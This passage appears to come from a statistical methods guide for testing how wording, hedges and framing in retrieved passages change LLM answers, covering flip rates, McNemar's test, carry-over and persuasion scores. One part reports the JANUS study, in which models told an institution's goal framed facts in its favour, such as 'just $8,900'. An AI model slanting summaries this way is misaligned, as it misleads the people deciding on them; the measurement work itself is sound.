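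A judge's verdict can also change when it scores the same answer again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a flip rate of 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running a judge at least five times. Giving identical answers to the same question one score removes some of this noise.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tester asks 400 questions with the original passages and again with strict paraphrases.

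| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the original** | 290 | 30 |
| **Wrong with the original** | 28 | 52 |

The tester then runs the original passages a second time, and 16 answers switch between right and wrong.

Accuracy change = (28 − 30) / 400 = −0.5 percentage points

Flip rate = (30 + 28) / 400 = 14.5%

Rerun variation = 16 / 400 = 4%

Excess = 14.5 − 4 = 10.5 percentage points

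McNemar's test, which Ross and colleagues used on their paraphrases, finds no net change. With b answers turning wrong and c turning right, its statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (2 − 1)² / 58 ≈ 0.02

The test counts only the 58 answers that flipped, and their split of 30 to 28 is almost even, so the p-value is about 0.90. A split of at least 37 to 21 would have been significant at the 5 percent level. If all 400 answers had flipped, 200 in each direction, the test would still have found no net change.

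The tester can apply McNemar's test to the flips to find out whether rewording flips more answers than chance does. This compares the number of questions that flipped only after rewording with the number that flipped only on the rerun. If no question flipped both times, the counts are 58 and 16, χ² is about 22.7, and the p-value is below 0.00001. Any overlap would make the imbalance stronger. The 95 percent confidence interval for the excess is widest with no overlap, when it runs from about 6 to 15 points.

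An excess of 10.5 points doesn't mean that wording changed exactly 42 answers. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly from the original and q from the paraphrase. If the tester reruns both versions and subtracts their average variation, the expected excess for that question is

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

A complete switch contributes 1, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 contributes only 0.09. The excess could therefore come from 42 complete switches or from smaller shifts on many more questions. The figure of 10.5 also depends on the assumption that answers from the paraphrases vary as much from run to run as answers from the originals, since the tester in the example reran only the originals.

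Ning found a similar pattern in a real system after enlarging the document collection, without deliberately rewording any passages. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 400 questions twice with a small collection and twice with a larger one. Its answers differed in meaning 21.1 percent of the time between collections and 10.9 percent between reruns with the same collection, a difference of 10.25 points. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points with the larger collection.

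Nearly all of that excess came from 40 questions on which the model gave one answer both times with the small collection and another both times with the large one. For 35 of them, none of the four answers matched the answer key exactly, so a count of right and wrong answers would have missed the change. A tester should compare the answers with each other as well as with the key.

### How many questions to use

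The number of questions depends on what the tester wants to detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a convenient approximation for a net change in accuracy:

smallest detectable change = 2.802 · √(d / n)

Here d is the share of answers that flip and n is the number of questions. The constant gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of that size at the 5 percent significance level. In the worked example, d is 0.145 and n is 400, so the smallest detectable change is 5.3 points. Detecting a real loss of 2 points would take about 2,850 questions, while detecting an excess flip rate of 10.5 points would take about 130. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of d.

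Many sample-size calculators assume two separate groups of questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that a common shortcut for adapting them to paired data gives about half the number of questions needed, such as 515 instead of 1,028. Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For example, if 50 questions draw on the same document, one awkward paraphrase could affect them all.

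Averaging several runs also makes small differences easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes the noise in generating answers from the noise in choosing the questions. Averaging reduces only the first kind, so it can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging lowered the smallest significant difference between two typical models that answered the same questions from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

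### Testing a hedge or a slant

Rerunning the same prompt shows how much answers vary when nothing changes. To test whether a particular feature matters, such as a hedge, the tester also needs a strict paraphrase without that feature. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1 percent when they only paraphrased a sentence. In a separate test of gender and style changes, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between reruns, but only 2 of those 14 were significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text.

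A test of how the hedge "may have lowered" affects answers should include a paraphrase that changes about as many words but keeps the firm claim. If the hedge flips 12 percent of the answers and the paraphrase flips 11 percent, there is little reason to attribute most of the flips to the hedge. This control works only if the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because a change in meaning will flip more answers and could hide a real effect of the hedge.

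Flip rates also don't show the direction of a change. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B read a biography and decided whether the person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender in the text to female consistently made "professor" less likely, but raised the flip rate only 0.7 points above the rate for a paraphrase. A hedge could similarly push every answer slightly towards doubt while flipping few of them.

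### Framing carry-over in open-ended answers

To measure how much the framing of passages carries over into answers, the tester writes favourable and unfavourable versions of each passage that state the same facts, then scores the framing of passages and answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable).

carry-over = (A₊ − A₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

P₊ and P₋ are the average scores of the favourable and unfavourable passages, and A₊ and A₋ are the average scores of the answers based on them.

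In another invented example, the passages score +1 and −1, and the answers score +0.4 and −0.2. The carry-over is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, so 30 percent of the difference in the passages' framing appears in the answers. A value of 0 would mean none of it did, and a value above 1 would mean the model exaggerated the difference. The midpoint of the two answer scores is +0.1, which may reflect a slight lean in the model or favourable facts.

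*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) uses a related equation for bias in the embedder, the model that turns text into vectors for the search:

system bias = s · embedder bias + language model bias + noise

The sensitivity s plays the same role as carry-over. It is near 0 if changing the embedder's bias barely affects the system and near 1 if the change passes through in full.

The tester should average the scores before dividing, because the ratio for a single question is unstable when its two passages have similar scores. The tester doesn't need to subtract rerun variation, since random increases and decreases tend to cancel in the average. Real effects in opposite directions also cancel, so the tester should report how widely the differences vary between questions.

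### Checking the framing judge

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) give an example in *JANUS* of a framing judge that people have checked. They asked 12 models and model settings to summarise six facts for someone facing a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance. One instruction was neutral, and the other gave the model an institution's goal, such as increasing enrolment.

Qwen3-8B compared the wording of each sentence with the fact behind it and scored the wording −1, 0 or +1. For instance, describing an annual maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" favours the insurer. Including the goal in the instruction raised the average framing score by 0.20. A tester could use the same method to measure how much wording carries over from passages to answers by changing the passages instead of the instruction.

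The researchers checked 100 of the judge's scores by hand, with nearly equal numbers of each score. They agreed with 79 (kappa = 0.685). In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge's score was more favourable than theirs. Such a bias would distort a comparison between versions only if it affected one version more than the other.

The measured effect also depended on the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced Qwen3-8B as the judge, the framing effect in Qwen3-8B's own summaries rose from 0.185 to 0.294. When measuring carry-over, the same judge should score both the passages and the answers, so that any general tendency towards extreme scores affects both parts of the ratio.

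Two people also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. When the overall distortion score was high, they judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent when the score was low. This is better evidence than agreement on single sentences because it concerns the impression a whole text leaves.

A sentence-level framing score misses omissions. A summary that left out every drawback and described the benefits neutrally would score 0. Giannouris and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-8B match each sentence to the facts it expressed. The model's matches agreed with a manual check on 97.8 percent of 600 decisions, but most were easy cases in which the fact was absent. The model missed 11 of the 65 facts that the manual check found, so a tester relying on it would report some facts as omitted when they were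 present.

A judging model can itself be sensitive to the wording under test. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that judges of that period, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing certainty or uncertainty, especially uncertainty. If a hedged passage leads to a correct but hedged answer, and the judge marks it wrong because of the hedge, the test records a flip that didn't occur. A tester can check for this by writing pairs of answers with the same content but different wording and seeing whether the judge scores them alike. People should also score a sample of answers from every version.

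Averages are safer than counts that depend on a cut-off. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used three judges to measure how loaded terms and premises shifted models' political stances. The average effects were similar with each judge, but one measure of how often the stance reversed ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on the judge.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

A passage can change how likely an answer is without changing which answer the model gives. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure this with a persuasion score for passage c and question q:

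ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum covers every possible answer a. The term p(a | q) is the answer's average probability over all the passages in the test, which is not the same as its closed-book probability. The susceptibility score shows how easily passages in general sway the model on a question. It is the average persuasion score, weighted by how common each passage is:

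χ(q) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, q)

Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" when asked if lartovane lowers the risk of stroke. The probability of "yes" is 0.9 after a firm passage and 0.5 after a hedged one. If the two passages are equally common, the average is 0.7, and the scores are

ψ(firm) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

ψ(hedged) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

χ = (0.116 + 0.087) / 2 ≈ 0.102

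The scores are in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. All three would be 0 if the wording made no difference, and about 0.693 if one passage made "yes" certain and the other made "no" certain.

Both persuasion scores are positive, although one passage put the probability of "yes" above the average and the other put it below. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a targeted persuasion score to show direction. Its simplest form is the probability of a chosen answer with the passage minus its probability without the passage. If the probability of "yes" without a passage were 0.6, the firm passage would score +0.3 and the hedged one −0.1. Another form accounts for the distance between answers, so a move from 3 to 8 on a rating scale counts for more than a move from 3 to 4.

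Du and colleagues (2024) used their scores to compare real people, places and works with invented ones. On open-ended questions, Pythia 6.9B, an older open model, was significantly less susceptible for the real ones in 73 of 122 topics. A test that uses only invented facts may therefore overstate how much wording matters for familiar ones.

These scores require the probability of every possible answer. Some commercial models, including Claude, don't provide these probabilities, and a free-form question has no finite list of possible answers. Even with open models, both studies used only the probability of the next token, which can't distinguish answers that begin alike, such as "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 500".

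When probabilities are unavailable, the tester can run the same input repeatedly and count the answers. If 18 of 20 runs produce "yes", the estimated probability of "yes" is 0.9, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.70 to 0.97. Small samples also inflate persuasion scores, because two equally persuasive passages will rarely produce the same counts. With few runs, the difference in the share of "yes" answers is a safer measure, since chance is as likely to raise it as to lower it.
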